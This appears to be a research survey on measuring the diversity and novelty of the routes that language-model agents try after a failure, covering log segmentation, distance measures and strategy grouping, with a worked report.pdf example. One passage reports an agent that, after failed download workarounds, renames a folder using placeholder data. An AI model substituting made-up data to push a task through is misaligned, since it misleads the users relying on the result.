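# Measuring the diversity and novelty of the routes an AI agent tries after failure

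## Failures, attempts and routes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and reads the results before it chooses again. The ordinary code around the model, called a scaffold, supplies its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. When an agent's first approach fails, it may repeat that approach in slightly different words or try something else. Several metrics measure how much the attempts differ. Few studies have applied them to what agents do after a failure, and most record only whether the agent recovered.

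Suppose an agent has to convert a text file, report.md, into report.pdf. It calls a document converter, but the call fails because the converter's PDF engine, the separate program that lays out the pages, is missing. The agent could call the converter again with other options, or it could export the report as a web page and print that page to PDF from a browser. In everyday speech both are "trying again", and each adds one to a simple count of tries.

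### What a trajectory records

A trajectory is the full record of one run: observations, reasoning and actions in order. For agents that work in a computer terminal, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, write it as

$$\tau = \bigl(o_0,\ (r_t, a_t, o_t)_{t=1}^{T}\bigr)$$

Here $o_0$ holds the instruction and the first observation, and each turn $t$, up to the last turn $T$, adds a piece of reasoning $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$. The task consists of the instruction, an environment and a grader. The environment is usually a container, an isolated software system that researchers can rebuild at will. The grader is a script that checks whether the agent achieved the required outcome, whatever route it took.

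A route is the concrete sequence of actions or states by which the agent tries to reach the goal. A strategy is a class of routes that rely on the same mechanism. For example, printing the web page from Firefox and printing it from Chrome are two routes that belong to the same strategy.

The length of a trajectory depends on the unit used. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result as a step, whereas the earlier work it builds on counts all three together as one iteration. A run of twenty iterations therefore has about sixty steps, and a rule such as "no new approach within ten steps" covers about three iterations under the first convention but ten if each iteration is treated as a step.

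### What counts as a failure

Failures are easiest to find when they produce an explicit signal. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for tracebacks (the error reports printed when a program crashes), failing tests and non-zero exit codes (the numbers a command returns when it fails). Of the 47 failed coding runs they studied, 7 showed no such signal after the agent's first edit. Only the final check against the task's own tests showed that those runs had failed.

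Some errors look like successes. In an example from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message back. To find such errors, the researchers replayed finished runs and flagged every change that departed from the reference solution. They treated each flag only as a candidate error, since a departure may be a valid alternative. Anyone who measures variety needs the same caution, because a detector that treats every departure as an error will count valid alternative routes as failures.

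A third sign of failure is an action that changes nothing. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through the states of the environment. A cycle is either an action that leaves the state unchanged or a detour that returns to its starting state, and consecutive repeats of the same cycle count as a loop. This works well for a puzzle or a board game, but in a terminal the rule needs an exception, because reading a log file also changes nothing and may be the most sensible thing to do after an error.

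Failures differ too in the response they call for. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, study the first request to the model that contains a failed tool result, which they call the decision step, and sort errors by the correct next action:

- After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the same call, provided that repetition is safe.
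- A fixable error names a value to change, and the agent should call again with the new value.
- An unrecoverable error, such as a denied permission, calls for stopping and telling the user.
- An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) builds the same contrast into its test environment, where a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time and a retry after a permission error never does. So trying something different after a failure is sometimes a mistake. Woo and colleagues found that when a transient error appeared in the tool's output without further guidance, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was right. Repeating the call would not fix the missing PDF engine, however.

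### Cutting the log into attempts

An attempt is a series of actions that pursues the goal by one approach and ends in success, an error or a change of approach. An attempt that repeats a failed strategy, exactly or with superficial changes, is a retry. The boundaries between attempts are not marked in a log, so the analyst has to place them, and their placement affects every number computed afterwards.

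Suppose the agent calls the converter four times with different options, gets an error each time, then exports the report to HTML and prints it successfully from a browser. Under the definition above, the agent made five attempts, four of them with the broken PDF conversion. If every command counts as an attempt, it made six, and the export and the printing look like two separate ideas. If only a change of approach starts a new attempt, it made two. The share of attempts spent on the broken conversion in the same log is therefore four fifths, two thirds or one half, depending on the definition.

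A simple way to classify what an agent does after a failure is to check whether the name of the tool changes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) labels the response to a failed call a "retry" if the next call uses the same tool and a "switch" if it uses another. In one of its three agent stacks, 68% of failures led to a switch and 21% to a retry; in the remaining cases the agent made no further call. These figures measure changes of tool, which are a poor guide to changes of strategy. A terminal agent runs nearly everything through a single shell tool, so a move from a converter to a browser would count as a retry. Sending the same doomed request through a second tool would count as a switch.

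Fixed windows of, say, ten turns do no better. Wei (2026) points out in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* that a window can split one investigation or merge the end of one idea with the start of the next. He instead has a coding agent declare its hypothesis about the cause of the problem whenever it adopts a new one. The stretches between declarations vary widely in length, with a median of 9.5 tool calls and one in ten containing 37 or more.

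Wei then checked whether a reader could find the boundaries from the agent's behaviour alone. He hid the declarations and marked the boundaries himself in 13 runs, seeing only the commands, their outputs and a machine-written explanation of each command. With 62 marks, he found 24 of the 40 declared boundaries, while 62 marks placed at random would have found 11.5 on average. He knew the criterion in advance, so the result may overstate how well the method works. A rule that split the log after every test run did no better than chance. These results suggest that a reader can identify changes of approach only roughly, though they cover whole coding runs, including stretches before anything had failed.

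A second model can also divide up the log. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) prompts a model to split a recorded run into consecutive subgoals that cover every action exactly once, including mistakes and loops. Because the subgoals must cover every action, the analyst can't leave out awkward stretches. But subgoals are finer than strategies, so a single attempt can contain several, such as exporting to HTML and then printing the result.

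The analyst also can't rely on an agent's own statement that it has changed its approach. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes a log in which a team of agents gets stuck on a web postage calculator. The coordinating agent notes that it is in a loop and announces a new plan, which is to retry the same calculator from scratch. An analyst could reasonably mark a boundary at that announcement, but the steps after it are still a retry of the same approach.

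### Diversity, novelty and coverage

Once the log is in pieces, three different quantities are available.

Diversity is how different the attempts in a set are from one another. An agent's attempts are more diverse if it tries to fetch a blocked file by direct download, from a mirror site and from a local backup than if it tries the direct download with three different time limits.

Novelty is how different an attempt is from a stated reference set, such as the agent's own earlier attempts. If the agent tries the direct download twice and then turns to the backup, the backup is novel compared with its earlier attempts. Other agents may use the backup routinely, so a novelty score can only be interpreted if its reference set is named.

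Coverage is the share of feasible strategies that the agent tries. A feasible route is one that would reach the goal in the current environment, whether or not the agent is allowed to take it. If only the mirror and the backup hold the file, an agent that tries only the mirror has covered half of the feasible strategies. An agent that tries five very different strategies, none of them feasible, has high diversity but zero coverage.

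One reason to measure the diversity and novelty of routes is to distinguish adaptation from repetition, which activity counts cannot do. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that in 48.6% of failed runs, agents kept using tools intensively after an error without recovering. It classified these runs by the number of calls after the error, which doesn't show whether the agents repeated failed approaches or tried different ones. Singh and colleagues did label individual actions, and found that in altered environments, the models that adapted poorly retried failed approaches more often.

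Engineers also want better search. Extra attempts take time and money, and repeating a hopeless strategy wastes both. The remaining reason is more theoretical. If an agent meets an obstacle and reaches the same end another way, that is some evidence that its behaviour is directed at that end. Varied actions are not evidence of this if they are unrelated to the obstacle.

### Successive attempts and continuations

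Researchers can collect the attempts in two ways, which suit different questions. The obvious way is to let a run continue and record its attempts in order. These are the attempts that users see, but each one depends on those before it, because the model reads its earlier failures before it acts again.

The dependence can be strong. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured it in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the probability of the failed call was 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the transcript contained the call and its error message. Most of the rise came from the presence of the call's text, since a neutral acknowledgement in place of the error message produced 83% of the effect. The size of the effect may not carry over to the much larger models that run most serious agents, but the point about method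 does, because any model that reads its own transcript can be influenced by it.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues for a similar effect in larger systems. One vendor reported that its coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three tries, whereas independent tries would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts left in the context, but the paper's own comparison cases weaken that inference. Another agent, which started fresh on each try, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, against 86.7% if the tries were independent. Some tasks are too hard for the agent, and pooling them with easier ones makes even unrelated tries look dependent. This could also explain much of the vendor's gap.

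Successive attempts also end once the agent succeeds. An agent that finds the browser route on its second try makes only two attempts, while a weaker agent may make ten. Comparing the variety of their attempts directly would penalise the better agent for succeeding sooner.

A continuation, which is a fresh run resumed from a saved state just after the failure, avoids both problems. Researchers can draw as many as their compute budget allows. Shen and colleagues rebuild the container by re-executing the recorded commands, compare every output and the set of changed files with the original, and give the agent its recorded messages with nothing added. They change only the random seed. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) does much the same for agents that operate a graphical desktop, with five continuations from each saved state. The runs are independent given that state, because none has access to what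 another did. They still share a history, so a tendency to copy the failed call will show up in all of them.

Shen and colleagues could exactly replay only 70 of 94 runs, because the rest printed values that changed from one execution to the next. The choice of saved state also matters. When four language-model judges marked the first mistake in the 47 failed runs, 43 of their 162 marks fell after the point from which resumed runs hardly ever succeeded. Continuations from such a late state would show variety among attempts that nearly all fail.

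The resumed runs must also be able to differ. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token, or piece of text. Dokme and colleagues ran 5,760 continuations, but they ran each model only once per condition from each saved state, and the open models always chose the most likely token. Most of these runs also inherited another model's history. This design is suitable for comparing recovery rates between models, but it cannot show how varied any one agent's responses are.

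### The report.pdf case

In the report.pdf task, the failure is easy to place. The converter behaves like Pandoc, a program that by default makes PDFs through the typesetting system LaTeX and needs a LaTeX engine on the machine. The trouble is common enough: jpluimers (2018), in *Atom.io package pandoc convert requires pdflatex for converting to pdf*, got the message that the engine was not found, and installed it. Such a converter can also use other engines, but in this case none is present, so every request for a PDF meets the same obstacle. Four strategies would work:

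- **A:** install the missing engine.
- **B:** export the report to HTML and print it from a browser.
- **C:** write the PDF with a Python library.
- **D:** open the report in a word processor and save it as PDF.

The browser, the library and the word processor are already on the machine. The task forbids installing software, so A is feasible but not permitted. This distinction matters for coverage.

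Agents X and Y each continue six times from the state saved right after the converter's first error message. Only the first substantive attempt in each continuation counts. Listing the files or checking which programs are available is not an attempt, and later attempts are excluded because they depend on how the first one went.

| Continuation | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converter again, with the full file path | Converter again, with the full file path |
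| 2 | Converter again, with the input format named | B |
| 3 | Converter again, with the options in another order | C |
| 4 | Converter again, with a different output name | B |
| 5 | Converter again, with a different page size | D |
| 6 | Converter again, from inside a short script | C |

All six of X's attempts are retries. Y retries once and takes B twice, C twice and D once. Neither agent tries A. The order of the rows doesn't matter because each continuation starts from the same saved state.

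## Distance between two sequences of actions

In the report.pdf task, a reader can easily see that agent X repeats itself and agent Y does not. Measuring that difference requires a distance, which is a rule that takes two attempts and returns 0 if they are the same and a larger number the more they differ. Most distances in use range from 0 to 1. Diversity and novelty scores are often calculated from distances between pairs of attempts, so a mistake in the distances affects those scores too.

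Researchers designed almost none of these distances for attempts made after a failure. They built most of them to compare plans that a program computed in advance, whole runs by different models, or a run with a reference solution. The distances can be adapted, but each gives misleading values for some pairs of attempts, and comparing attempts after a failure raises further problems.

### From commands to comparable actions

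A log contains raw commands, and one command can take many forms. Both of these lines ask the converter for the same file:

```
pandoc report.md -o report.pdf
pandoc --output=report.pdf ./report.md
```

Two commands can do the same thing but be written differently, and a naive comparison of their text would count them as two routes. Canonicalisation maps raw commands to a common form before they are compared.

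In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) parse each shell command into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together. They traverse the tree in a fixed order to produce a signature, with tokens for control structures such as loops, program names, and normalised arguments. Two commands with the same structure get similar signatures even if their file paths differ.

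A coarser method keeps only the kind of action and its target. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reduces each step of a coding run to one of nine types, such as reading a file or running a command, plus the file or other object involved, so that runs from different scaffolds can be compared. The parser in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) sorts calls into ten kinds of operation and also records whether a file is a test and whether an edit creates, changes or deletes it. It counts rejected calls in the total number of actions but excludes them from proportions. Studies of failure should include them, because a rejected call may be the only action in an attempt.

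The program's name alone isn't enough to compare two commands. *FACET* (2026) analysed 39,136 shell commands from 1,270 successful runs and found that three programs, cat, python3 and ls, accounted for 69.5% of them. Because python3 can run any script, agent X's sixth attempt, which called the converter from a script, could look the same as agent Y's use of a Python library. *FACET* therefore also analyses arguments, redirection and the content of scripts, although its parser can't fully recover commands that a script builds as it runs.

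Canonicalisation can just as easily remove too much. The command `pandoc report.md -o report.html` differs from the failed one only in a file extension, yet it is the first half of strategy B. If canonicalisation removes file names, the start of the browser route becomes identical to the failed conversion. A workable compromise for this task is to keep the operation and the type of output ("convert to PDF", "export to HTML") and drop paths, page sizes and the order of options. All six of agent X's attempts then reduce to "convert to PDF". The level of detail kept determines much of the result, so the analyst should fix it before computing any scores.

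A language model can also assign the labels. *Skill Transfer* (2026) turns a run into an ordered list of steps. Each step gets one of six general roles, such as setup, validation or recovery, and a more specific label for the technique. The model labels a strong agent's run and a weak agent's run in a single pass, because the same technique can get two names in separate passes. An analyst with a dozen attempts can avoid the same problem by labeling them together or supplying a fixed list of labels.

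Some commands reflect the scaffold more than the route. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite*, ran one model on terminal tasks under three scaffolds. One scaffold makes the agent keep a record of its workflow, and in the successful runs under it, 29.6% of commands managed that record. A distance between such a run and one from another scaffold would count this bookkeeping as a difference in route. The analyst can remove these commands first or compare only attempts made under the same scaffold.

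### Edit distance and Jaccard distance

If every step worked, the converter route would be (read, convert, check) and the browser route would be (read, export, print, check). "Read" means looking at the source file to learn its format, and "check" means opening the finished PDF.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For sequences $A = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ and $B = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, let $D(i,j)$ be the cost of turning the first $i$ actions of $A$ into the first $j$ actions of $B$. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and

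$$D(i,j) = \min\bigl\{s(a_i,b_j) + D(i-1,j-1),\ \ 1 + \min[D(i,j-1),\, D(i-1,j)]\bigr\}$$

where $s$ is 0 if the two actions match and 1 if they don't. The distance is $D(m,n)$. To get from the converter route to the browser route, replace "convert" with "export" and insert "print", which makes 2 edits.

Long attempts have room for more edits than short ones, so it is common to divide by the length of the longer sequence, as *CostBench* (2025) does when it compares an agent's path with a reference path:

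$$d_{\text{edit}}(A,B) = \frac{D(m,n)}{\max(m,n)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

Jaccard distance treats each attempt as a set of actions and measures how little the two sets overlap:

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two routes share "read" and "check" and contain five distinct actions between them, so the distance is $1 - 2/5 = 0.6$.

Jaccard distance compares sets of actions, so it ignores order and repetition. The attempts (export, print) and (print, export) have a distance of 0, although an agent that prints before it exports will print an old page or nothing. Two runs that differ only in whether they call the converter once or forty times also have a distance of 0, which is a problem because the measure is supposed to help detect repetition.

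Edit distance has the opposite fault of counting changes in order even when the order doesn't matter. Suppose one attempt is (make folder, read, convert, check) and another is (read, make folder, convert, check). The agent can create the output folder before or after reading the report with the same result, but the edit distance is 2 out of 4, or 0.5, the same as for switching from the converter to the browser. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on mapping tasks, has a similar problem. Its tasks have many valid routes that differ in the order of independent steps or in the choice between interchangeable operations, and the paper leaves defining equivalence between routes to future work.

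The cost $s$ can also take values between 0 and 1. *AgentLTL* (2026) sets it to 0.5 when two calls use the same tool with different arguments and to 1 when the tools differ. With canonical actions, a retry with a new page size is then closer to the original call than a switch to the browser is. With raw calls, the two are often equally far from the original, because the original program and the browser both run through the shell tool and either change costs 0.5.

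Dividing by the longer length also means that two attempts can both be close to a third yet as far as possible from each other. For example, (list files, convert) and (convert, list files) are at distance 1, the maximum, but each is only 1/3 away from (list files, convert, list files). This can't happen with Jaccard distance because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two attempts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The difference matters when an analyst groups attempts by how close they are.

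Failure cuts attempts short, which distorts both measures. In the log, the converter attempt stops at the error, so its sequence is (read, convert). Its distance from the full browser route is 0.75 by edits and 0.8 by Jaccard, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 when both routes are complete. Part of the increase arises only because one attempt failed and the other succeeded. One remedy is to compare each attempt only up to the step meant to produce the PDF.

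### Distances from automated planning

In automated planning, a program works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of what each action needs and what it changes. Planning researchers had to define differences between plans long before language-model agents existed. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) wanted a planner to offer a few really different plans when it doesn't know the user's preferences. These are complete plans that nobody has tried yet, so the work concerns first ideas rather than attempts after failure.

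A simple distance between two plans is the Jaccard distance between their sets of actions. It can be computed from the plans alone.

Another measure is the Jaccard distance between the two plans' sets of causal links. A causal link exists when one action supplies a fact that another action needs. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one plan consists of the actions $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and another of $a_1, a_2, a_4$. They share two of four actions, so the action distance is 0.5. The causal-link distance is 4/7, or about 0.57, because the plans share three links and each has two of its own. Each plan has two unshared links because $a_3$ and $a_4$ depend on different earlier actions and each has its own link to the goal.

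The effect is larger in the report.pdf task. In the converter route, "read" supplies the file's format to "convert", which supplies the PDF to "check". In the browser route, "read" supplies the format to "export", which supplies a web page to "print", which supplies the PDF to "check". If we count only links between the agent's own actions, the routes share none, so their distance is 1. Creating the folder at a different point doesn't change the links, so the harmless swap gets a distance of 0.

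That looks like a clear improvement, but it gives wrong results for other pairs. The table compares four pairs of routes, and every route includes "read" and "check".

| Pair of routes | Same strategy? | Edit | Jaccard | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert / export, then print from a browser | No | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Convert / install the engine, then convert | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
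| Export and print from Firefox / export and print from Chrome | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Make folder, read, convert / read, make folder, convert | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the three distances gives both pairs with different strategies a higher value than both pairs with the same strategy, as a good distance would. Installing the engine adds only one action to the failed route, but that action makes the conversion work. Switching between Firefox and Chrome doesn't change the mechanism, but it changes every causal link that involves printing. An analyst could correct for this by giving both browsers the same canonical name, but would have to decide in advance that they are equivalent.

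The remaining planning distance compares the states that the plans pass through. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, for instance which files exist. If the plans produce $k$ and $k'$ states after the start, with $k' \le k$, then

$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{k}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k'} \Delta(s_i, s'_i) + (k - k')\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the Jaccard distance between two states. Each state of the longer plan that has no partner counts as a full difference of 1. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version in which the shorter plan stays in its final state until the longer one ends. They describe two plans with no action in common, whose action distance is therefore 1, and their state distance is 13/18 (about 0.72) under the first rule and 0.5 under the other. So plans with entirely different actions can pass through fairly similar situations, but much of the number depends on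 how the analyst treats unequal lengths.

State distance has a serious weakness for failed attempts because a failed command often changes nothing. If a Python script crashes before it writes a file, it produces the same states as the failed converter call, so the distance between them is 0 even though the agent tried something new.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, tested such measures on pairs of plans that they considered clear cases. In one pair, two fifteen-step delivery plans were identical except that one used truck 0 and the other truck 1. In the other pair, the plans contained the same actions but delivered the crates in a different order, which the researchers regarded as a real difference. They report similarities, which the following distances subtract from 1:

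| Pair of plans | Researchers' view | Actions | States | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plan, other truck | Alike | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Same actions, other delivery order | Different | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

The action distance ranks the two pairs in the wrong order, and the state distance gives them nearly equal values. But the researchers chose the pairs to show strengths and weaknesses and judged them themselves, so the cases don't show how often the measures fail.

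Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) proposed the uniqueness measure in the last column. It counts two plans as the same if every action of one also occurs in the other, and as wholly different otherwise. It is meant to discount padded plans, which add pointless steps, and permuted plans, which put the same steps in another order. It would rightly discount a retry that differs from the failed attempt only because the agent listed the files first, but it would also wrongly discount "install the engine, then convert" as a padded version of "convert". The formula in Abdelwahed and colleagues checks only whether the first plan is contained in the second, so an analyst has to apply it in both directions.

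They also propose comparing when each plan achieves each part of the goal. The resulting distance is 0 for the truck pair and 0.33 for the reordered deliveries, which fits their view of both cases. This measure is of little use in the report.pdf task because the goal has only one part, so it would record only when the PDF appears.

### Removing the steps that every route needs

Every successful route to report.pdf in this example reads the source and checks the result. These steps make any two attempts look more alike but don't reflect what the agent chose to do. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes such steps in a measure called Action Graph Similarity. The measure was designed to detect whether one model had picked up its habits from another through distillation, which means training on the other model's outputs.

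The calculation starts with a graph of the run. Each tool call is a node that stores the tool's name, arguments and result. Sequential edges connect consecutive calls, and a dependency edge connects two calls when the later one takes an argument from the earlier one's result. To find dependency edges, the researchers search for matching values and ask a language model whether each argument came from the earlier result. The model agreed with human annotators on 96% of 50 sampled edges.

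Next comes the removal. For each task $t$, take the set $\mathcal{M}_t^*$ of models that solved it. The mandatory tools are those that all of these models used:

$$F_t^{\text{mandatory}} = \bigcap_{M \in \mathcal{M}_t^*} \text{Tools}(M, t)$$

Any other tool that at least one successful model used is optional. The method then compares two models on three sub-scores:

- **Optional tools:** the share of optional tools on which the models make the same choice, either to use the tool or to skip it.
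- **Sequence:** how often the model reads immediately after it writes, how often it reads immediately before it writes, and how often it calls the same tool again after an error.
- **Dependency:** the share of calls that reuse an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of dependencies, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls.

Sequence and dependency each give a list of three numbers per run. The method compares the lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their proportions match, regardless of how large the numbers are. The final score is the average of the three sub-scores.

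Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks, 50 each from airlines, retail and telecoms. They removed mandatory tools when measuring agreement on tools. Leaving these tools in raised agreement by an average of 12.2 percentage points for models from other providers, and shrank the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 from 20.8 points to 5.0.

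They also trained a small model on 200 of Claude's runs. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The trained model moved closer to both by nearly the same amount when measured by standard graph edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. This is good evidence that the new score detects something specific to the teacher, Claude, but it comes from only one trained model, and the dependency sub-score rose for both Claude and DeepSeek R1.

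The comparison covers whole runs, successful and failed, and doesn't isolate what happened after an error. However, for three pairs of models, the sequence scores lay between 0.89 and 0.91 on tasks that both models solved, but between 0.58 and 0.83 on tasks that both failed. This suggests that models that behave alike on tasks they solve may differ more on tasks they fail.

Comparing attempts instead of models would take several changes:

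- The unit becomes the attempt, and canonical actions replace tool names. Otherwise the single shell tool of a terminal agent would count as mandatory, and removing it would leave nothing to compare.
- The required steps have to come from successful attempts in the same environment, and these must include more than one strategy. If every success went through the browser, "export" and "print" would count as required and disappear.
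- Optional actions have to come from failed attempts as well. The original list contains only tools that some successful model used. No successful attempt in the report.pdf task uses "convert to PDF", so agent X's retries would not register at all.
- The sequence and dependency scores need replacing. An attempt that ends at its first error has no rate of retrying after errors, and two short attempts that never write anything get a similarity of 1 by convention.

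The dependency score also gives too much weight to the length of the longest chain, which is a whole number such as 3, while the other two values can't exceed 1. Two runs with the values (0.3, 3, 0) and (0.9, 3, 0.5) have a similarity of about 0.97, even though the second reuses results three times as often as the first.

The same removal is easy to apply here. Without "read" and "check", the converter route is {convert} and the browser route is {export, print}, which share no actions, so their Jaccard distance rises from 0.6 to 1. But the removal also magnifies superficial differences. Printing from Firefox and printing from Chrome are the same strategy, and the distance between them rises from 0.4 to 0.67. Converting and installing the engine first are different strategies, but the distance between them rises from 0.25 to only 0.5, so they are still closer together than the two printing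 routes.

The scaffold also affects this score. Yang and colleagues found that, on 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 21% of optional tools under a minimal scaffold and on 76% under one with instructions to combine actions and use efficient tools.

### Tool names, file states and text

When an agent has a separate tool for each job, the sequence of tool names is a usable description of its route. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) defines tool-sequence similarity as 1 minus the normalised edit distance between two runs' sequences, averaged over all pairs of runs. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The average similarity was 0.87 for the tool sequences but only 0.69 for the tools' arguments, which were compared step by step with a Jaccard measure. The agents' final messages matched exactly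 in fewer than 5% of cases, so checking those messages for exact matches would make nearly all runs look different.

These are repeated runs from the beginning of a task, not attempts after a failure, but they still help in choosing how much detail to keep. Models and tasks with more consistent tool sequences had more correct runs, whereas consistency of arguments had no significant relation to correctness. In that setting, different arguments were mostly different ways of asking for the same thing. In a terminal, two routes may differ only in their arguments, as with `report.pdf` and `report.html`. If the agent runs everything through the shell, the converter route is three shell calls and the browser route is four. Their tool-sequence similarity is 0.75, which is below 1 only because the routes differ in length.

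The step-by-step comparison of arguments has a different problem, because it matches calls by position. If two attempts are identical except that one begins by listing the files, every later call is matched with the wrong call in the other attempt.

For coding agents, an analyst can ignore the commands and look at what they did to the code. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, track how much of a known fix the agent has yet to reproduce. If $\phi(x)$ is the set of changes that separates the code in state $x$ from the original, and $S$ is a collection of verified fixes, the distance at time $t$ is

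$$D(t) = \min_{x^* \in S}\left(1 - \frac{|\phi(x_t) \cap \phi(x^*)|}{|\phi(x^*)|}\right)$$

Suppose a verified fix changes six lines. An agent that has written two of them is at distance 0.67. If it then deletes one, the distance rises to 0.83. Gupta and colleagues define backtracking as the difference between the current distance and the lowest distance so far. They applied the measure to coding runs from a collection of about 154,000 runs by 38 models, but did not analyze the stretches after a failure separately.

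This measure gives the distance from an attempt to a solution, so two attempts can both be at 0.5 whether they contain the same half of the fix or opposite halves. The Jaccard distance between their sets of changes would compare the attempts with each other, but that comparison would still be textual. If two agents make the same repair but one names a variable `path` and the other names it `file_path`, they may have no changed lines in common. The original measure also does not count additional edits, so an attempt that contains the complete fix and a hundred unrelated changes is at distance 0.

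Text embeddings avoid exact matching. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists serves as the distance between the texts. An analyst could embed a one-sentence description of each attempt without needing a parser or a list of labels.

Embedding distance is meant to measure difference in meaning, but it often measures difference in subject matter. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025) compares suggestions from three models and a group of expert editors for improving five documents. These were first suggestions, not new attempts after a failure. The average distance between suggestions was 0.65 to 0.67 for the models and 0.54 for the editors, though the researchers had discarded model suggestions that were too similar to earlier ones and had not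 done this for the editors. The models mostly proposed additions, while the editors often deleted, simplified and restructured. The models therefore had larger embedding distances even though they drew on a narrower range of kinds of edit.

For a document about food on a backpacking trip, one model suggested a section on the joys of cooking outdoors and another suggested recommending vitamins. The subjects differ, but both suggestions just add material, so a measure based on subject would overstate the distance between them. With attempts at a computer task, the likely error is to understate the distance. "Convert the report to PDF with LaTeX" and "convert the report to PDF with a word processor" share most of their words, so an embedding would probably place them close together, although only the first depends on the missing LaTeX engine.

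Since the measures fail on different pairs, combining them may help. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, did this for the plans of robots and simulated cars. They asked people to mark each action in a plan as expected or not, then fitted a regression that predicts the resulting scores from the action, causal-link and state distances. An analyst could fit the same kind of model to pairs of attempts that readers have judged to be retries or changes of approach. The fitted weights would be reliable only for tasks similar to the ones the readers judged.

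## Grouping attempts into strategies

A distance gives one number for each pair of attempts, but many questions about an agent need a simpler answer, such as a count of the strategies it has tried or a yes or no on whether its latest attempt repeats a failed one. To answer these questions, the analyst sorts the attempts into groups and treats each group as one strategy.

An analyst can make two kinds of error when sorting attempts into strategies. A splitting error counts a rephrasing as a new strategy. If the analyst gives every distinct command line its own group, agent X seems to have tried six strategies, although all six calls need the same missing PDF engine. A merging error puts strategies that work by different mechanisms into one group. If the analyst groups the browser, the Python library and the word processor together as "other software", agent Y seems to have found one alternative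 to the converter when it found three.

An analyst can overstate how many strategies an agent tried by splitting one strategy into several groups, or understate it by merging different strategies into one. If the analyst makes both errors, the total can still be correct, so a plausible number of groups doesn't prove that the attempts were grouped correctly.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of a strategy doesn't specify when two routes rely on the same mechanism. One practical test is to ask what has to be true for each attempt to work. Each of X's attempts works only if the converter can find a PDF engine. Printing from a browser works only if the browser can open the exported page and save it as a PDF, neither of which requires the engine. Every attempt also relies on conditions that nobody doubts, such as free disk space, so the test has to focus on the step meant to get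 past the obstacle.

Whether two attempts belong to the same strategy depends on what went wrong as well as on what the agent did. If a server refuses all requests from the agent's network address, switching to a second download program is a retry, because that program will fail for the same reason as the first. If the obstacle is a missing PDF engine, Firefox and Chrome both get past it in the same way, so they belong to one strategy. If the obstacle were a crash in Firefox, switching to Chrome would be a change of strategy.

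Two calls to the same tool can also belong to different strategies. For example, the converter needs the engine to produce a PDF but not to export HTML.

Changing a parameter usually leaves an attempt's mechanism the same, but sometimes it changes the mechanism. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes an agent trying to download a file with the program curl. The file service redirects the request to another address, which curl follows only when the command includes the option `-L`. The agent omits this option at four separate steps and gets an empty result each time. After 15 steps of failed workarounds, it renames the folder using placeholder data. Adding `-L` would have changed what the attempt relied on, because the file would no longer have had to be at the first address, whereas a longer time limit would have left that requirement in place.

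In the report.pdf task, the comparable option switches the converter to a different PDF engine, which also fails because no engine is present. This attempt is a retry if the condition is "some PDF engine is present" and a new strategy if the condition is "this particular engine is present". Both wordings describe the same attempt at different levels of detail, so the test doesn't determine which one to use.

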